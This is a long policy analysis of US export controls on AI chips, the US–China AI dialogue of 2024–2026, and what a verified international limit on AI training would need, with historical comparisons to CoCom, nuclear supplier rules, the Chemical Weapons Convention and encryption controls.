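| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory two weeks later |
| 2025 | No official AI dialogue | The H20 was restricted in April and licensed again in August |
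| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start AI talks | BIS had relaxed its policy on the H200 in January |
| September 2026 | First talks under Trump; agreement on a channel for reporting AI incidents | The H200 policy remained in force |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions using AI | The remote access rule took effect the same day |

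The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement, and China's delegation used it partly to complain about American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments held no second round under Biden. The controls may have contributed to that, but the talks had stalled before BIS restricted memory exports in December.

Beijing is willing to break off talks to show displeasure. In July 2024 it suspended discussions on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. But it does not appear to have cancelled a scheduled AI meeting over the chip controls.

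The lack of US–China AI dialogue in 2025 probably had more to do with Washington's priorities than with the controls. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) list several obstacles to cooperation, including the new administration's emphasis on AI's opportunities over its dangers and hawkish attitudes in both countries. Washington restored sales of the H20 that summer, but no AI dialogue followed.

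Only the first half of 2026 fits the theory well, when Washington relaxed its H200 policy in January and the two leaders agreed in May to hold talks. But the trade truce they had made the previous October and growing worry about AI may also explain that agreement. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) lists the risks of increasingly powerful models as a subject of the planned meeting. Fudan University (2026) thought the Beijing summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

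The September session was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi visited Washington soon afterwards, and the governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up the incident channel, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

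The dialogue then continued despite two disputes. In October China's commerce ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). On 16 November BIS announced the remote access rule. Xi still met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen that week, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

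Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement on military AI the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, but did not say how either would check that the other was complying. It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue met separately from the summit.

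So tighter controls have not prevented talks, but they could still make them less useful. The timing of the talks doesn't rule this out, because nothing agreed so far requires either country to give up any capability. Sharing testing methods and reporting accidents are in each government's interest even if it trusts the other very little. A limit on training would be a much harder test of cooperation, and neither government has offered one. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI's security risks. Xi had little to lose by asking, since a country that is behind gains from rules that restrain the country ahead.

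The AI dialogue is now part of the trade consultations, so officials who discuss AI accidents do so alongside those who discuss tariffs. That would make it easier to exchange chips for safety commitments, but a serious trade dispute could also end the AI talks.

### What do Chinese officials and scholars say?

Chinese ministries have condemned the controls and asked for more dialogue, sometimes on the same day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the remote access rule coercive on 17 November. He said it ran counter to the two sides' understandings and would harm Chinese companies. The commerce ministry said Washington had "generalized the concept of national security", but it also hoped for a return to consultation and cooperation, according to Global Times.

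Guo had been more conciliatory in September. Asked whether the new AI dialogue was enough to govern the technology worldwide, he said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel. "We are willing to maintain communication and exchanges with the U.S.," he added, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's stated position, then, is that the controls are illegitimate but the talks should continue.

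Xiao Qian, who helps to run Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, wrote about the dispute over distillation in April 2026. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, she argues that Washington once worried mainly about AI's ethical risks and harms, but now mixes safety with strategic competition. To American policymakers, she writes, "slowing competitors is becoming an equally important objective". When Americans use the word "safety" both for preventing harm and for slowing competitors, a Chinese reader has trouble telling which they mean.

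Xiao thinks this complicates international cooperation but makes dialogue on military AI and infrastructure security more urgent. She also expects outside restrictions to speed up China's efforts to innovate at home. Asia Times describes a similar consensus among Chinese commentators in July 2026, who expected more curbs and thought they would only push companies towards self-sufficiency. Some of them claimed that the US had asked for AI talks because it feared China was getting ahead.

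These public statements come from people with good reason to oppose the controls, so they may exaggerate the harm. Officials can't easily praise a policy that hurts their own companies, and scholars at leading Chinese universities may not feel free to contradict them. The statements are better evidence of how Beijing wants to present the controls than of what it would do without them.

### China's safety institutions

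China created its counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes in February 2025, a month after the Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its prominent members include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

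Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and, as of mid-2025, did not test models itself. Some of its members did, including for whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of this work was sometimes hard to judge. Several of the experts seemed worried about catastrophic risks, while the government probably supported CnAISDA more because it wanted to take part in international discussions.

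Chinese safety research has influential supporters. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts the heads of the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory among the most outspoken scientists on the subject. Companies must also register generative AI services with the government. They have to document where their training data came from and pass tests covering 31 listed risks, according to Lawfare. Much of this concerns what a model may say rather than how to keep a powerful system under control, but it has made checking models routine for Chinese officials, while US officials are only starting to do so.

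None of this proves the controls are harmless. China might have built stronger institutions or shared more of its work if relations had been better. But it does count against The Cairo Review's 2025 claim that American policy has "blocked" progress on an international system for AI safety. The two governments agreed to the incident channel, a small piece of such a system, with most of the controls still in place.

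### Is China racing to build general AI?

It isn't obvious that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says the Chinese AI community thinks less about when AGI will arrive, or about AI that rapidly improves itself, and more about practical applications. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, which includes an interview with him, also points to how openly Chinese companies release their models and publish their research. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would have reason to stop companies from sharing this work.

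Singer and colleagues similarly report that China's leaders have prioritized economic growth and the spread of AI through the economy. In August 2025 the government set a target for AI devices and agents to be used across more than 70% of key sectors by 2027, but it set no comparable target for reaching AGI.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek has aimed for AGI from the start, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence. Chinese models have also stayed close behind the best American ones. A company can end up in a race by trying to keep its customers, regardless of its government's views on AGI.

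The controls could change Beijing's priorities. If Chinese leaders saw AI mainly as a way to make factories more productive, Washington's insistence that AI would decide the balance of power may have changed some of their minds. The Cairo Review calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy for this reason. The idea is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it because the relevant discussions are secret. DeepSeek's success startled American investors, and Xi met the company's founder afterward, in February 2025. That success may have taught Chinese leaders as much about AI's importance as any export rule did.

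### Would there be a race without the controls?

Talk of a race began well before the October 2022 controls. In July 2017 China's government published a plan to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The same year, according to The Cairo Review, Dario Amodei, who now supports the controls, warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". In 2021 a commission set up by Congress urged the United States to win the technological competition with China.

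American politicians kept talking about a race even while relaxing the controls. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", in July 2025, the same month it announced that the H20 chip would return to China. Officials whose predecessors had cited the race to justify restricting chip sales now cited it to justify allowing them, on the theory that China should depend on American technology.

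Most of the rivalry between the US and China, and probably most of the rhetoric that goes with it, would exist without the chip controls. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats worldwide to raise concerns about Chinese companies distilling American models. The two countries also accuse each other of spying, and their armed forces want AI for weapons whether or not Nvidia can sell to Alibaba. Hostility was already high in 2022, which in the race model makes it more likely that the benefit of the lead the controls created outweighed the harm from the anger they caused.

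The controls have changed the rivalry most in the physical resources the two countries compete over. Before 2022, Chinese developers could buy the same Taiwanese-made chips as American ones, so both countries depended on TSMC's factories for the best AI. Now those factories mainly serve China's competitors. The Cairo Review raises the concern that Beijing might act against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not, if it believed American companies were close to AGI with chips made there. China's claim to Taiwan is far older than AI, and China would also lose foreign chips, materials and trade in a war. But the controls have weakened one of China's reasons to leave TSMC's factories running.

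## What would a coordinated slowdown need that the controls do not provide?

In a coordinated slowdown, the United States and China would have to declare their AI chips, let each other check what the chips compute, and accept the same limits on training. The chip controls already give Washington the means to deny chips to other countries and some ability to track new chips from the factory. They do almost nothing to bind American developers or give China a share in running the system.

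### What do the proposals ask for?

The most complete draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Companies could keep using their existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The limits are strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

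The draft would enforce them as follows:

1. Within 120 days, each country registers every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and places it in a facility open to inspection. It updates the register every 90 days.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they can't monitor has to stop making AI chips.
3. Inspectors, cameras, power meters and repeat runs of declared work show what the chips compute. If the inspectors still can't tell, the owner has to switch the chips off.
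4. Members can normally buy chips from one another, but officials presume denial for sales to non-members.
5. Members can request an inspection of a suspected site. Once the inspection has approval, the host has 24 hours to grant access.
6. A violation can lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres.

The draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a limit on training alone would gradually stop working.

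Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on how to verify an agreement and don't specify its rules, which might, for example, require a company to test whether a model gives help with weapons before releasing it widely. They describe six sources of evidence, each of which should be able to expose a violation without the others. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies could be used with little preparation. The other three are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. A determined government could probably get round these three until engineers solve several open problems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term because physical inspections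 can often replace technology that isn't ready.

Export controls play a fairly small part in this literature. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including these three. Seven of the eight call for a register of chip locations and seven for on-site inspectors, but only three include export controls on AI chips.

### What do the controls already supply?

| What an agreement needs | What the chip controls provide | Supplied? |
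|---|---|---|
| A count of existing chips | Records of some foreign sales, but none of sales within the United States | Partly |
| Control of new production | Checks on foundries' customers and limits on machines and memory, but no view inside Chinese factories | Partly |
| Declared data centres | Information about some foreign sites | Partly |
| Checks on what large clusters compute | Almost nothing | Missing |
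| Inspections | BIS visits to foreign buyers | Partly |
| Denial of chips to non-members | Licensing power over almost every advanced AI chip made outside China | Supplied |
| A response to violations | Penalties and blacklists for companies, but no agreed response to a government | Partly |
| Limits on research | Controls on sharing some technology with foreigners | Missing |
| Joint control and equal limits | Nothing | Missing |

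Some of the partial entries are weaker than they look. BIS's records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many are on site today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep such logs and report twice a year.

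Inspections can also fail. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the people who host inspectors against a list submitted in advance and testing whether the machines work. A government hiding a training project could deceive inspectors much more effectively than a smuggler could.

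### Where the controls and an agreement pull apart

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and export controls mostly don't apply to chips that stay there. Chinese negotiators would want to know about those chips before they discussed chips in third countries such as Malaysia. Even if the United States had a complete register of its chips, it would have to give them access to it.

The thresholds don't match either. Under the remote access rule, a data centre can supply Chinese customers with about 760 H100s before anyone needs a licence on that ground, which is 47 times the number at which the MIRI draft requires registration. On the assumptions used earlier, those chips could pass 10^24 operations in about 38 days. That would break the agreement, but BIS would have no reason to look at the site.

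Inspection on this scale would require many more people. Scher and colleagues compare it to nuclear power inspection, where American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each plant. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Two inspectors at each would mean 670 to 2,650 people, or twice that if both governments insisted on their own teams. BIS's whole enforcement unit has 299 positions. Many of those data centres don't run AI, but companies have also built large new ones since 2023.

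American officials can refuse to license the sale of a chipmaking machine to SMIC, but they can't put an inspector in its factory or require Huawei to report where it delivers its Chinese-made chips. Only Beijing could allow that, and it would have little reason to do so unless Chinese inspectors could visit American data centres.

Washington runs the chip controls alone, while the MIRI draft gives the United States and China equal places on an executive council. But the council needs consensus to inspect a suspected site, so a government suspected of cheating could veto the inspection. It could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Each country would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and decide by itself whether to retaliate, much as it would without an agreement.

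The controls conflict most deeply with a slowdown because they try to preserve the American lead, while a slowdown has to restrain whoever is ahead. A sevenfold advantage in compute would let American companies serve more users, but not train a larger model than the treaty allowed. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American technological lead, and argue that an American pause without China would gain only about six months. Some of the lead would last for a while because companies could still run their existing models.

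Export policy would also have to change direction. American officials now presume denial for sales of the best chips to China and let most allies buy them freely. Under the draft, China could normally buy chips if it joined, while an ally that refused to join could not.

### Could a country hide enough chips to cheat?

A register is useful only if each side believes the other has declared nearly everything. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the chips to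 particular sites, though it looked only for large sites.

Satellites can find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because sites that large need distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but owners can disguise their sites.

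How much this matters depends on the training limit. Two of the eight proposals would set it at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

| Size of hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very likely | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably, unless the owner disguises it | 28 hours | 3 years |
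| 1,000 | Probably not | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | No, as it fits in a shipping container | 4 months | 320 years |

The times assume, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips work with 8-bit numbers at half their top speed. A limit of 10^27 operations is much easier to verify than one of 10^24, because a cheat would need a cluster large enough for satellites to see. Verifying the lower limit would depend heavily on sales records, informers and the honesty of local police. But if training methods keep improving threefold each year, in a little over six years a developer could use 10^24 operations to reach the abilities that take 10^27 today. Governments would then have to lower the higher limit or slow research on training methods.

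Smuggling makes all of this harder. The chip controls help when BIS keeps chips off the black market, because inspectors would have fewer to find later. But Chinese buyers may also have learned to conceal their purchases because of the controls, and they would be reluctant to declare chips they had obtained illegally. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for these buyers.

Inspectors also have to recognise forbidden work at declared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users could disguise a training run so that monitoring software classifies it as permitted. It says that under an agreement, the authorities would probably know about large clusters, and covert projects would probably use small, unmonitored data centres.

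### What would close the gaps?

| Gap | What it would take | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date inventories of exported chips | A BIS rule | About a year |
| A register of chips and data centres in the United States | A statute | Two years or more |
| Chinese inspectors at American sites | A treaty and a statute to carry it out | Several years |
| A register of Chinese chips and monitoring of Chinese factories | A treaty | Several years |
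| Reliable checks on what chips compute | Inspectors at first, then new hardware | Two to five years for the hardware |
| Equal limits on training | A treaty and laws in both countries | Several years |

Avellar and Grunewald chose measures that officials or companies could introduce within about a year, so the first estimate is the most reliable. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to count chips and check how much compute cloud companies supply to each customer. These auditors could later help verify an agreement, although Beijing would want its own auditors.

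The Chip Security Act suggests how long a statute might take. Its sponsors introduced it in 2025, and if it becomes law this month, its main requirement will apply from December 2027. A register of American chips would probably meet more resistance because it would burden every large American AI company. A president could start sooner by requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did for large training runs, but a successor could withdraw the order.

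Moving small clusters into shared facilities would also raise constitutional questions. Scher and colleagues think the government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, if it paid compensation. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

The treaty estimates are the least certain. The first START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, but a frightening accident could produce an agreement much faster. The MIRI timetable, which puts the largest clusters under monitoring on the first day, assumes governments have already prepared for it. The hardware figure comes from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and two co-authors, and Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that it still held. It covers chip features that could withstand attacks by a capable government that is afraid of getting caught.

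So far the two governments have agreed to much less. The White House described the dialogue they set up in September as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Scher and colleagues sketch gradual steps towards their treaty, including a joint declaration by the two leaders and a secure channel between officials. The incident channel would roughly serve as that secure channel. Other steps are confidential yearly lists of data centres and advance notice of the largest training runs. Neither would require new verification technology, and both would test the governments' intentions better than another general statement.

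### Could Washington trade the controls for a slowdown?

The United States could offer to relax its chip controls if China accepted verified limits on training. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for an AI safety pact, according to the news site Domino Theory. The Japan Times (2025) described looser chip controls as one of China's biggest requests of American officials in recent years.

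Washington has already shown that it will negotiate over the controls. Fortune (2025) wrote that the 15% revenue deal on the H20 turned them into "something like a bargaining chip". Since then the government has changed the rules in return for money and trade concessions, so it would be odd to rule out doing the same for a safety commitment. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) observes that neither Biden's nor Trump's officials have convincingly explained what would allow them to relax the restrictions. A safety bargain could give the controls an end point by making verified limits on Chinese and American training a clear condition for relaxing them.

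Baker and colleagues also argue that if inspectors could check how buyers used exported chips, Washington might not need to restrict sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more.

A bargain that traded chips for inspections would give China more of the compute the United States wanted to limit. Suppose the United States sold China 500,000 B200 chips on condition that every one went into an inspected data centre. They would equal about 1.1 million H100s and raise China's compute by roughly 40% from ChinaTalk's spring estimate of 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Inspectors would see only 29% of China's total. A Chinese company could move its chatbots onto the new chips, where inspectors would find nothing wrong, and use its old chips for a secret training run. The bargain would therefore have to cover China's existing chips before the new ones arrived.

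Washington could lower the risk by delivering the chips in stages. If it sent 50,000 a month and stopped after a violation in the fourth month, China would have 200,000 rather than 500,000. Renting would be safer, because a cloud company can switch off a customer's access. BIS could try renting on a small scale without a new statute. It could license a data centre in Malaysia to supply Chinese customers above the 12,000,000 TPP limit if the operator let both governments' inspectors check for large training runs. Beijing might find this easier to accept than imports, since it preferred companies to keep most of their H200s abroad. The AI Overwatch Act could block this option for the newest chips.

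Neither side could be sure that the other would keep its promise. Trump reversed the H20 ban within months, and BIS could tighten the rules again just as quickly. China could expel inspectors in a day and keep any chips already delivered. A law that committed the United States to its side of the bargain would reassure Beijing, but it would make it harder for Washington to respond if China cheated, unless it included an exception for violations.

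China's need for American chips is also falling. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that Chinese officials would rather accept weaker chips for a time than depend permanently on the United States. Their continued limits on H200 imports support this argument. If it is right, offering finished chips will win fewer concessions from China each year, and Washington would do better to bargain soon.

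Offering chipmaking equipment and parts might win more cooperation from China. In August 2025 China complained that the controls made it harder for its companies to produce their own AI chips, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025), and one insider said relief would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". This is probably the concession China wants most, but it would also be the hardest to take back, because a factory can keep making new chips long after an agreement collapses, while AI chips usually become outdated within a few years. For this reason, the MIRI draft lets members buy chips fairly freely but requires American and Chinese consent for each transfer of chipmaking machines.

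MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep export controls out of the AI talks. They want a modest exchange of technical practices on dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, not an arms-control negotiation. Trade disputes would then be less likely to disrupt the talks. This is good advice for sharing test methods, but it could not produce a slowdown, because neither government would have to give anything up.

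The controls would still affect the talks even if they were left off the agenda. Paul Triolo, a consultant, wrote in his newsletter that publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying would make technical dialogue harder, according to Domino Theory.

A verified limit on American training may be worth more to China than chips. China is behind, and the limit would assure it that the United States would not pull further ahead, which no purchase of Nvidia chips could do. There are also signs of Chinese interest in the dangers of AI. MacCarthy describes a recent report by a committee linked to China's internet regulator that covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control in terms familiar to Western researchers. If China's leaders share those concerns, equal limits might persuade them without a large sale of chips. But Washington would need a domestic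 law to make that offer credible, since BIS has no power to limit what American companies train at home.

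## Have controls aimed at a rival ever become shared safety rules?

Parts of such controls have. Western governments kept a list of nuclear goods to deny to the Soviet bloc, and after the Cold War that list passed to a group that included Russia as a full member. The American office that licensed chemical exports also took on the inspection work of a treaty that Russia and China have joined. But no embargo on a rival in the four cases below turned into limits that both sides accepted for themselves.

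Four differences help explain how far each case went: whether the rivals shared a fear, whether the rule bound the country that wrote it, whether anyone could check compliance, and whether the goods had a mass civilian market. CISSM (2023), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, lists similar factors in its review of controls on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

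### CoCom and its successor

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty, and its staff of about 20 worked in an annex of the American embassy in Paris. Its members, eventually 17, kept common lists of nuclear, military and industrial goods. Any member could block another's sale of a listed item to the bloc. The United States was the member most likely to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*.

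CoCom's controls rested on its members' fear of the Soviet Union, not on a concern they shared with it. The historians John Krige and Mario Daniels explain in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (2023) that from the 1970s the main American goal was to stay at least one generation ahead in militarily important technology. Allies often thought Washington went too far. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration tried to make British, French and West German companies break contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline. Their governments resisted, and Washington backed down.

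American controls also depended more on the buyer than on what the goods could do. In 1983 the Commerce Department moved China into its most liberal export category, alongside Western Europe, because Washington wanted China's help against the Soviet Union. The value of approved licences for China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985, according to a Phenomenal World review of Daniels and Krige's history of the controls.

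CoCom closed in March 1994, and 33 countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement to replace it in July 1996. *The Reincarnation of COCOM* (Lipson, 1999) describes how a dispute over Russia's membership nearly prevented this. Russia had agreed to sell submarines, tanks and aircraft to Iran, so the United States wanted to start without it. European governments thought an arrangement without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate, and the United States dropped its objection in June 1995.

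The new members kept CoCom's informal structure, its system of national licensing and much of its approach to listing goods. CoCom's nuclear list went to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a narrower list replaced the industrial one, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. But members lost the power to block one another's sales and no longer had to give advance notice. If one country refuses a sale and another then approves an essentially identical one, the second only has to tell the first within 60 days of the approval.

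The 1991 Gulf War gave Wassenaar's members a common worry by revealing how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced. They agreed much less about Iran. When members first exchanged information on dual-use exports in 1996, on a voluntary basis, only half of them submitted any, though participation soon improved.

Admitting Russia also gave it a say over future rules, because members add items to the lists by consensus. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, reports that Russia has vetoed new items in Wassenaar and two similar groups. Since 2024, some members have gone outside the arrangement to adopt controls on important technologies, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

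### Nuclear secrets and nuclear supply

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, starting with uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Less than two months later, Congress passed a law that stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

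The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Both governments had reason to fear a nuclear war, and the plan would eventually have bound the United States too. But the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own weapons programme while only the United States had bombs.

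Cooperation came much later and over a narrower problem. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how Kissinger, the secretary of state, then proposed a private meeting of the main nuclear suppliers, and how American officials approached Moscow that October. The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter but could become one, and the officials assumed it should be involved from the start.

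France was harder to persuade than the Soviet Union. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear powers. Kissinger promised the French that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. Seven countries, including both superpowers, met in London in April 1975 and agreed on guidelines in November. The countries would export listed nuclear goods only under international safeguards, which let inspectors check how the buyer used them, and would show restraint in selling the technology for making bomb material.

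The superpowers could agree because the rules were aimed at other countries. Neither had to give up a warhead or admit inspectors to its weapons plants, and the rules were voluntary and covered only exports. The goods also had few sellers and a small civilian market. The group did worse with goods that had a larger market. Its first list left out dual-use equipment, and in 1978–79 British officials discovered that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network was trying to buy ordinary electrical inverters for machines that enrich uranium. The group stopped meeting in 1978 over internal disagreements and resumed only after the discoveries in Iraq.

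CoCom continued throughout this period. The United States was still restricting nuclear exports to the Soviet Union when it invited Moscow to help write rules for everyone else, so shared rules were possible while the embargo was still in place.

### How BIS came to host chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans members from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Companies make some of the same chemicals for ordinary purposes. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Members must therefore also collect declarations from private companies and let international inspectors visit some of their factories.

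The American government needed an agency to do this. The Bureau of Export Administration, which became BIS in 2002, already licensed exports of these chemicals under the rules of the Australia Group. Governments had formed that group in 1985 after the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war. In 1997 the bureau's head told Congress that its licensing work had given it substantial experience protecting companies' secrets. Environmental regulators couldn't simply share their existing data, because their rules covered different chemicals and left out companies that only used the chemicals.

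Export control law was not enough to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, so Congress passed a separate act in October 1998. President Clinton's *Executive Order 13128* (1999) then divided the work between two departments. The State Department deals with the international inspection body, while the Commerce Department writes the rules for industry, obtains search warrants if a company refuses entry, and can revoke violators' export privileges. By 1999 a single office handled both chemical export licences and treaty compliance, according to that year's report by the Bureau of Export Administration. The first inspection of an American company took place in May 2000, more than seven years after the United States signed the treaty (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006).

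The work is now routine and fairly cheap. The Commerce Department's 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* counts 675 declarations and other filings and 21 inspections in a year. An average inspection costs the government about $25,000 and the company about $12,000. The programme costs the department roughly $944,000 a year, or 0.4% of BIS's 2026 budget.

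The Chemical Weapons Convention meets the conditions better than any other case here. Washington and Moscow both had large stockpiles and came to see chemical weapons as more of a danger than an advantage. The ban applies to the United States, which finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. Inspectors can compare a factory's records with its declaration and test for banned substances. The civilian market for chemicals is huge, but the treaty puts most of the burden on the few companies that handle the most dangerous ones. In 1997 officials expected about 2,000 American sites to file declarations, more than 90% on a simple form giving little more than location and a range of output.

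The system still has gaps. The 1998 act lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and stops inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Inspecting declared factories also doesn't rule out secret work elsewhere. In 2018, Britain accused Russia of a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, a few months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its last declared chemical weapons.

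The treaty did not originate in an embargo on the Soviet Union, and it did not replace export controls. The bureau's head assured Congress that the United States would keep restricting chemical exports to Iran and Libya even if they ratified it. This history is therefore better evidence that an export control agency can be reused to carry out shared safety rules than that controls aimed at a rival can become such rules.

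### Why did the encryption controls collapse?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition, and American companies could generally export software only with keys of up to 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French student found one this way in eight days, using machines at his research institute and elsewhere.

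Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys, and adding bits takes a programmer almost no work. Foreign companies could write strong encryption from published descriptions, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Banks and online shops needed such products, so increasingly the controls mainly sent customers to foreign suppliers.

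From the end of 1996, Washington let companies export 56-bit encryption products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. Few foreign buyers wanted a product that American officials might be able to unlock. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most of the restrictions and let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review.

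Governments wanted to read criminals' messages, but none wanted another government to read its own. US export controls left Americans free to use any encryption they liked at home. Lipson lists encryption among the subjects on which Wassenaar members agreed, but even a common rule could do little about software, because anyone could copy it and nobody could count the copies.

### How do AI chips compare?

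| Case | Did the rivals share a fear? | Did the rule bind its author? | Could others check compliance? | Was there a mass civilian market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | No | Only its exports | Partly, through delivery records | For many industrial goods |
| Wassenaar | To some extent | Only its exports, at its own discretion | Hardly, since members report their own sales | For many industrial goods |
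| Baruch Plan | Yes | Eventually | Planned, but never tried | No |
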